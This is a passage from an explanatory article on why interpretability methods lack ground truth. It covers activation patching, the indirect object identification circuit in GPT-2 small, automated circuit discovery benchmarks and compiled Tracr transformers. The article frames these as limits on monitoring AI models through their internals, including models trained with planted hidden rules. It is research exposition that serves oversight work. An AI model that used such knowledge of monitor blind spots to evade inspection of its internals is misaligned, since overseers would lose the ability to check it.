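# The scarcity of ground truth in interpretability research and what it means for overseeing AI models by their internals

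## What an interpretability claim says and what could confirm it

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work that out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the job to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

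Explanations of trained networks are hard to check because researchers lack ground truth for almost all of these networks, meaning an independently known correct answer to compare an explanation with. A chemist testing a new method for measuring lead in water has ground truth when she uses a sample whose lead content she already knows.

This matters for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, because some proposals would hand part of that supervision to automated tools that inspect a model's internals. These tools will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss real problems without any outward sign, a risk that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, see in current monitoring methods. The tools' verdicts are of little use until someone knows how often they make each mistake, and nobody can measure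 that without cases where the right verdict is already known.

### What researchers look at

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and updates the vectors layer by layer. It uses the output of the last layer to score every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input.

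Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do most of the updating. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds in a weighted mixture of information from their positions. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and often seems to supply stored facts. Each component adds its output to a running total so, leaving normalisation aside, the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector, its embedding, plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added up to that point. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

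A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues give a small example with two attention heads. The name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared earlier in the text, and now a second "D" appears. One head has stored at the token "urs" the information that it came after "D". The other head uses that information to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

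Single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, so many researchers divide a network into features instead of components. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to stand for a concept, such as "animal" or "has four legs" when the input is "dog". They can find features without choosing the concepts beforehand by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a large learned set. The SAE learns an approximation h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, the columns of D are the features, and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Researchers who start with a concept can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

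### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

To find out whether something inside the model has an effect, researchers usually use activation patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ in little besides the landmark.

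1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. The model should favour "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the scores of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of the tenth MLP layer, with the one from the Louvre run. Everything after that point computes as usual.
4. See how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
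5. Repeat for the other layers, or for whatever components are of interest.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measurement. Here it is the raw score of "Paris" minus the raw score of "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, +4 on the Louvre prompt and +2 in the patched run. The patch has then raised the difference by six of the eight points between the two prompts, a recovery of 75 per cent.

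If swapping an activation between two prompts changes the model's answer, that is good evidence that the activation carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer, but it is no evidence about what the prompts have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a swap between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The experiment identifies the activations that separate Rome from Paris, but not whatever in the model determines that the answer should be a city.

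The direction of the patch matters too. Researchers can paste activations from a prompt that produces a behaviour into one that does not, to find which patch is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Or they can paste the other way and see which patch breaks it, to find what was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that the two tests can pick out different components. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Pasting in activations from random words breaks the behaviour at the head, at the neuron and at the embeddings of both words. But when researchers start from random words and paste in correct activations one at a time, only the neuron restores the behaviour, because patching the head still leaves the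 wrong word in the position of "Peace".

So someone who ran only the restoring experiment could report a circuit made of one neuron. Readers can see that this report is incomplete because Heimersheim and Nanda made up the circuit and explained how it works.

In the Nobel circuit, restoring the head does not change the output, even though the head carries one of the two words the answer depends on. An unchanged output therefore does not show that the relevant information was somewhere else, although null results are commonly read that way, including in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people outside the field. Redundancy can also mislead. Some models have backup heads that start doing a job when a researcher disables the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so an important head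 can look like a minor one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose the patch at the tenth MLP layer succeeded. A researcher might then write that this layer matters for the answer, that it looks up the city where a landmark stands, or that the model answers "Rome" because this layer looks up the city. These are separate claims, and the patch supports only the first, though all three can be mistaken for weaker and stronger versions of one finding.

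Localization means finding the components that matter for a behaviour. Patching is the right kind of evidence for it, but the result depends on how the patching is done. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the measure of success and the method of corrupting the input, and found that these changes could lead to different results. A claim that some layer matters is therefore hard to assess without knowing the measure and the prompts used.

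The patch leaves open several possibilities about what the layer does besides looking up a city. A layer that passed on the landmark's identity or its country might have shifted the output just as much, since the Louvre and the Colosseum are different landmarks in different cities and countries. Other prompts can help separate these possibilities. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using two prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country, so that the attribute varies while the landmark stays fixed. More generally, a description of what a component does implies something about inputs that nobody has tried yet, and it should be tested on those inputs. Looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate the component is a much weaker test, because people find patterns easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an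 early language model, in which annotators saw dramatically different meanings in the same directions of activation space depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

Claiming that a model gave an answer because of what a layer does requires still more evidence, since the layer might do exactly what the researcher thinks while the answer comes mostly from somewhere else. As Lin and Liu (2026) put it in *Position*, "Validation is not identification." A patch effect shows what changed when someone intervened. To infer the cause of the model's ordinary behaviour from it, a researcher must also assume that the named components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the output score reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions and test at least one of them, following the example of econometrics.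 Checking every pathway in a large model looks hopeless at present, but if the assumptions were stated, readers would at least know which later discoveries would undermine the claim.

A patching result is evidence only about the prompts in the experiment and others like them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The claim "The model says Rome because of this layer" may hold for short sentences about landmarks but fail in a long conversation about a holiday.

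### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Interpretability claims can be in doubt even when researchers can compute every activation on every input exactly. Researchers can often do this because they have white-box access, which covers a model's weights and activations, whereas black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs.

A model's weights fix every number it computes, but they do not determine which higher-level description of those numbers is right. The complete list of multiplications and additions predicts the model perfectly, but no one would accept it as an explanation. A description such as "it looks up the city" is easy to read but may be false. Any useful explanation falls between these extremes and leaves something out. The weights do not determine what can be left out, so someone has to judge whether the explanation omits the right things.

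The comparison with compiled programs fails here because a trained network never had source code. A compiled program usually did, and an engineer who obtains that code can check her reconstruction against it.

The problem also arises in small networks. Barez and colleagues recount a series of studies of networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm through representation theory, which treats the elements of a group as matrices. Stander and colleagues replied that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. Wu and colleagues then found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader framework that includes both. All three teams had access to the weights. Barez and colleagues conclude that several competing explanations can remain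 consistent with all the available observations. It is also unclear whether a network must have a unique right explanation, a question researchers have studied by counting every candidate circuit in very small networks.

### Where a standard of correctness can come from

The complaint that interpretability lacks a proper test is older than most of the methods above. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) said that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation to replace it. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation in the real task, for example with doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or using an explanation to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves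 no people and scores a formal proxy, such as how sparse the model is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, so their tests mostly measure whether an explanation is useful to a person. An explanation could pass these tests and still misdescribe the computation, which mechanistic work claims to describe correctly. They also thought proxies were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them. The same advice applies to mechanistic work, where any automatic score of an explanation needs some similar validation.

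In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and research organisations, divided the reverse engineering of a network's mechanisms into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace", and that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. They attribute this partly to the time and labour that validation takes. They propose testing a hypothesis by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. A researcher might use it to forecast activations, explain a strange failure, or build a replacement part by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 for the curve detectors of an image network. Their most demanding test is whether researchers can do a practical task better with the explanation than with rival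 methods that don't use it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's major challenges.

For someone who wants to check a method, and not just a single hypothesis, there are broadly four places to get a standard.

Expert analysis is the most obvious way to check an interpretability claim. Researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand, most famously the one for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small, and they can test whether a new method finds the same circuit. This check has the advantage of using an ordinarily trained network. But the experts' account is also a hypothesis, supported by patching and similar experiments, so when the two results differ, either could be wrong.

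A network built to a known design removes that doubt. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a transformer's weights, or train a network under constraints that push it towards a chosen algorithm. With a compiled program, the answer is about as certain as it could be. But it is unclear whether methods that succeed on such a network would also succeed on networks that nobody designed.

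Planting a behaviour in a model provides partial ground truth. Developers train the model to keep a secret or follow a hidden rule, then see whether investigators can find it. The developers can score the investigators because they know what they trained for. However, they generally do not know how the weights produce the behaviour, so they can check claims about what the model does but not about the mechanism.

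Finally, some scores can be computed without knowing the correct explanation. A prediction score measures how well an explanation predicts activations or outputs on new inputs. A reconstruction score measures how well the model performs when an SAE's reconstructed activations replace the originals. Good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an SAE may reconstruct the activations using a different algorithm from the model's own.

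Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how far it reproduces what the full model does, with scores of causal effect. One version, which Barez and colleagues call sufficiency, replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with reference values and divides the remaining performance by that of the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a ratio near 1 can be misleading, because some attention heads consistently push the model away from the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the helpful heads add 8 points of logit difference and the harmful ones take away 4, so that the full model scores 4. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also scores 4, so its ratio is a perfect 1 despite everything it leaves out. Comparing the model's whole output distribution would penalise the mismatch, but would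 also count variation unrelated to the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved.

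## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Other researchers have since studied this circuit more than any other in a language model, and have treated it as the correct answer when testing newer methods.

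They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of the second clause. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt uses one name twice and another once. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

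The task was appealing partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A model could complete these sentences correctly in some other way, so Wang and colleagues had to look inside the model for these steps.

### Tracing the answer backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes 144 candidates. Wang and colleagues started at the output and looked for heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input.

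Ordinary activation patching does not isolate a head's direct effect, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads its output. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. The receiver can be the final scores or the input of a later head.

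1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head held at its saved value, except the sender, which takes its value from the three-name run. The MLP layers compute as usual. Record what would now reach the receiver.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual.
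4. Measure the change in logit difference, averaged over a few hundred pairs of prompts.

In the first round, patching three heads near the end of the model sharply lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called them name movers, on the hypothesis that they copy whichever name they attend to. They tested this separately by passing names through the heads' weights to see what each head would write if it attended to one name alone. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This test adds evidence of what the three heads do to the patching evidence that they matter.

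The name movers have to attend to "Mary" and ignore "John", and further rounds of path patching identified the heads that influence where they attend. The full circuit has seven classes of heads.

| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy "John" to the position just after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
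| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when researchers disable the name movers |

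The signal about "John" mostly encoded the name's position. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from prompts in which the position information, the name information or both were wrong. The logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 when the position information is right and −1 when it is inverted, and t is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for an inverted one. The formula gives −1.32 when only the position is inverted. The measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John" even though the name information was still correct.

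When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, and one preferentially copies "John". The cut-off therefore determined the inclusion of nearly a third of the circuit's heads, although Wang and colleagues report that its exact value makes little difference to how the circuit performs.

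### How the circuit did on its own tests

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template. The average keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only had to determine which of the two names to output. They left every MLP layer intact, so those layers also contributed to the result.

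"Interpretability in the Wild" measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's. The full model's average was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit could do this well and still leave out half the mechanism. Imagine a model with two separate circuits, either of which can do the task alone. An explanation that mentions only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but it would wrongly predict that the behaviour disappears when someone disables that circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the gap

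|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. Then they ran a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time so as to widen the gap, and it found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the size of the behaviour itself. One of the sets that it found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Most of the sets mixed classes in this way, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. The model evidently has some further way of doing the task that the circuit does not contain.

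Their third test was minimality, meaning that the circuit should contain no unnecessary heads. Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues first removed some other heads, then checked whether removing the head being tested made a further difference. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. For one duplicate token head, the logit difference fell from 1.90 to 0.60, but for two of the backup heads it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set of other heads to remove for each head they tested.

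They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. It missed the model's logit difference by only 0.1, closer than the full circuit came. Omitting the negative name movers probably helped. Tests on random subsets quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but anyone who had looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it.

The circuit did pass one test on new inputs. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

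The largest acknowledged gap in the explanation is that it leaves out the MLP layers. Disabling all of them after the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model cannot do the task without them.

### Why few such analyses exist

Wang and four colleagues designed separate experiments for each class of heads, but ran out of time for some of the checks they wanted on the duplicate token and induction heads. Their work explains one behaviour, on 15 templates, in a model orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. When they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, so the explanation did not carry over directly.

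Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, note that circuit analyses have usually taken several people and much time, since researchers use the results of each round of experiments to plan the next. They collected published analyses that describe what each component does and sort the components into groups. The analyses covered six circuits, two of them for IOI in different models.

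In 2023, only two circuits besides IOI regularly served as standards. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In this greater-than circuit, early components respond to the "17" and late MLP layers raise the scores of numbers larger than 17. Heimersheim and Janiak studied a four-layer transformer without MLP layers that predicts the next argument mentioned in a Python function's docstring (the description inside the code). If the function takes "state", "size" and "shape" in that order and the docstring has covered the first two, the model should predict "shape".

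### An answer key for automated methods

Much of the labour goes into deciding which connections to keep. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated that step with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges at the level of detail they chose. ACDC works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

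Conmy and colleagues then compared the surviving edges with the circuits that people had found by hand. In one run on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the published circuit, and found all five of the circuit's component types. They also varied the threshold and plotted the share of published edges that ACDC found against the share of other edges that it wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. The table gives the area for three ways of running ACDC, which differ in what replaces an edge's activation and how the damage is measured.

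| Published circuit | Corrupted prompt, KL divergence | Corrupted prompt, the task's own measure | Zeros, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

ACDC scores high in the first column, where it beats both of the older pruning methods that Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison. But its IOI score falls almost to chance when it uses the logit difference or replaces activations with zeros. With zeros, one of the older methods scored 0.792 on IOI, well above ACDC. A researcher studying a new behaviour, with no known circuit to check against, would not know which column applied.

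ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. The model uses these heads, but they lower the logit difference, so an algorithm designed to keep that difference high can discard them.

ACDC was slow because it needed a separate run of the model for every edge it tested. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to small changes in that activation:

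estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) · gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimate for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of this estimate and kept the top ones. Measured against the same three human-identified circuits, their method did better than ACDC on two and worse on the third.

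Then they checked the estimates against real activation patching on the docstring task and found a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. (An R² of 1 would mean a perfect linear fit.) So a poor approximation of the causal effects agreed better with the human circuits, on the whole, than an algorithm that measured the effects directly. Evidently, a method can match the human circuits better without measuring causal effects better. Syed and colleagues warn that circuits found by people are imperfect and add noise to the score.

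Conmy and colleagues had a similar worry. They thought the published circuits probably included superfluous edges and missed important ones, and they put "ground-truth" in quotation marks. ACDC was also not fully independent of the circuits it was tested against. It automates the patching that human analysts had done by hand, and Conmy and Heimersheim had each worked on one of those circuits. Where patching misleads, it may well mislead the analyst and the algorithm in the same way, so that they agree on a mistake.

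*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) also used the IOI task to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It compared SAE features with a reference set of features built with supervision from known attributes of the task, such as the names and their order. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but these were less effective than the supervised ones for controlling the model's answer. The validity of the comparison depends on which attributes were chosen for the reference set, and that choice is again a human judgement about what the model represents.

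### What later work did to the key

The 87 per cent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied this procedure, still measuring faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. The score fell when they used activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, and also when they disabled outside heads at every position in the sentence rather than only at those the circuit specifies.

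Disabling edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Disabling edges at the specified positions gave a median score well above 100 per cent. This version of the test matches the claim of Wang and colleagues most closely, because they described their circuit in terms of specific connections. If they had seen such a score at the time, they might have been less confident in the circuit or included different edges.

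The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before the percentage is calculated, or a percentage is calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100 per cent. The second gives 137.5 per cent, the average of 75 and 200. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

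The average also hides a wide spread between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. An average is especially likely to obscure the model's mistakes because they are rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a study of whether circuits explain errors, counted only 884 mistakes in 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit could misrepresent all of them with little effect on its mean score.

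Some of the disagreement arises because the ablation methods test different things. Zeroing an activation removes even the information that all the prompts share, so the circuit must include the components that determine that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit can omit them. Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can matter even in a transformer compiled from a known program. In one such model, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but ran their algorithms with activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on two compiled models, using a correct circuit that matched the ablation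 and running every algorithm on edges. All three algorithms scored perfectly.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether the published circuits have the properties that people attribute to circuits, and turned those properties into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
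- **Independence.** After researchers disable the circuit, the performance of what remains should bear no statistical relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests, which suggests the tests are not impossibly strict. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. An induction circuit from a small transformer, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a pass only means that the data did not reveal a discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a discrepancy.

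They could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, without making either less faithful to the model's task score. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of edges and removed other heads first. But it means that an algorithm can score lower for leaving out edges that make no measurable difference.

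The circuits are still far from arbitrary. In the same study, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The evidence is much stronger for the name movers than for the eight backup heads, but using the circuit as an answer key gives every component the same weight.

### What has replaced the early comparisons

ACDC and the first version of attribution patching are now mostly baselines. Syed and colleagues had found that the effect of an edge levels off as its activation moves towards the corrupted value, so the gradient at the starting point overstates the effect. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Hanna and colleagues improved the estimate by integrating gradients, which means using the gradient at several points between the original and corrupted activations instead of at one. *Circuit Fingerprints*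 (2026) includes a version of this method, EAP-IG, among the leading methods it compares against.

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. It covers both artificial and ordinarily trained models, and two of its scores don't require a circuit found by humans. Both use a curve showing how faithful a method's circuits are at each size. One score is the area under the curve, and the other is the area between the curve and a perfect match with the model. These scores no longer depend on what Wang and colleagues found, but they still depend on how the benchmark disables the rest of the model, so the results of Miller and colleagues apply to them as well.

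Recent papers still test methods against the published IOI circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) presents a method that matched this circuit more closely than rival methods did, but matched the greater-than circuit less closely than ACDC did. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports the percentage of IOI heads that each method recovers, treating the circuit found by humans as ground truth. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, checks six algorithms against the same circuit and calls IOI the most replicated task in this literature.

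The reference circuit varies slightly across these studies. CircuitKIT's list of head classes omits the negative name movers. Haklay and colleagues give the circuit 18 heads in six groups, which is what remains without the backup name movers. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that different combinations of method and measure detected different, incomplete subsets of the IOI heads.

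### What a score against the key is worth

Suppose a new method returns 30 heads for the IOI task, and 20 of them are among the 26 in the answer key. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 20/30, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the key that it found, is 20/26, or 0.77.

Suppose that five of the method's ten apparent errors are real components that Wang and colleagues missed. The corrected key then has 31 heads, and the method found 25 of them, for a precision of 25/30, or 0.83, and a recall of 25/31, or 0.81. The key could also be wrong the other way. If five of the 20 matches are heads that never belonged in the circuit, the corrected key has 21 heads, and the method has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.71. The original score is the same in both cases. Someone would have to investigate the disputed heads to tell the cases apart, which is the work the automated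 method was supposed to save. There also may not be a single corrected key.

The small number of circuits would be a problem even if every answer key were perfect. If a method's true accuracy is p, its chance of giving the right answer on six independent circuits out of six is p⁶. This chance is at least 5 per cent only when p is at least 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.61. A perfect record on six circuits therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the method is right at least 61 per cent of the time. Showing 99 per cent accuracy in the same way would take about 299 successes without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

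The six published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used are also not six independent trials, because four come from GPT-2 models and IOI appears twice. Methods that rely on a language model carry a further risk that the model was trained on the published analyses. Haklay and colleagues found signs that their model had memorised at least one of them.

Even 61 per cent is optimistic for most uses, because the calculation assumes that the circuits are a random sample of those the method will be used on. Researchers picked them because they looked tractable. Wang and colleagues wanted a task with an interpretable algorithm. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an SAE study of GPT-2 small, uses IOI again because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These reasons are sensible, but they favour behaviours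 on which circuit analysis is likely to work. Presumably some analyses also failed and never became part of any answer key. As Syed and colleagues point out, nobody can compute this kind of score for a task that people do not yet understand, and those are the tasks for which an automated method would be most useful.

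## Transformers built or trained to contain a known program

A researcher can avoid the doubts about the IOI circuit by first choosing a mechanism and then making a network that carries it out. This method also makes it easy to produce more cases, but the resulting networks may be unlike the ones people want to understand.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each token of the input. Some operations change the value at each position separately, roughly as an MLP layer does. Others select which positions each position reads from and average the values there, roughly as an attention head does.

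Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

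Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take, given a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length.
3. Translate each node separately into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the vector that the layers read from and add to.
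6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled model this vector has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture must start with one. The first MLP layer writes is_x. In the second layer, an attention head attends equally to all positions so far and writes the average of is_x to frac_prevs. The last MLP layer does nothing. At the token "c", for instance, the head gives a weight of one third to each of "x", "a" and "c", whose is_x values are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes 1/3.

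A claim that the last MLP layer computes the fraction would be false. Researchers can still disagree about the connections, since Miller and colleagues showed that the correct set of edges in a compiled model can depend on how a researcher ablates the others.

### Why compiled weights look unlike trained ones

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. Each feature therefore lies along a single coordinate, and a reader can follow the computation by looking at the vectors. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Most of a compiled model's weights are also zero. RASP's attention either selects a position or ignores it, and RASP cannot express a component that only makes some next token slightly more likely, which is how the name movers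 in GPT-2 small work.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection to compress their vectors into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The running-fraction model did its task about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The average cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The compressed model seemed to store each number's target position as a single magnitude, whereas the compiled one used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of how the model sorted. Gradient descent makes a network more natural partly by letting it depart from its design, and the design then no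 longer provides ground truth.

### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) also used gradient descent, but penalised such departures. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. One follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and the other 85 follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer published in 2024.

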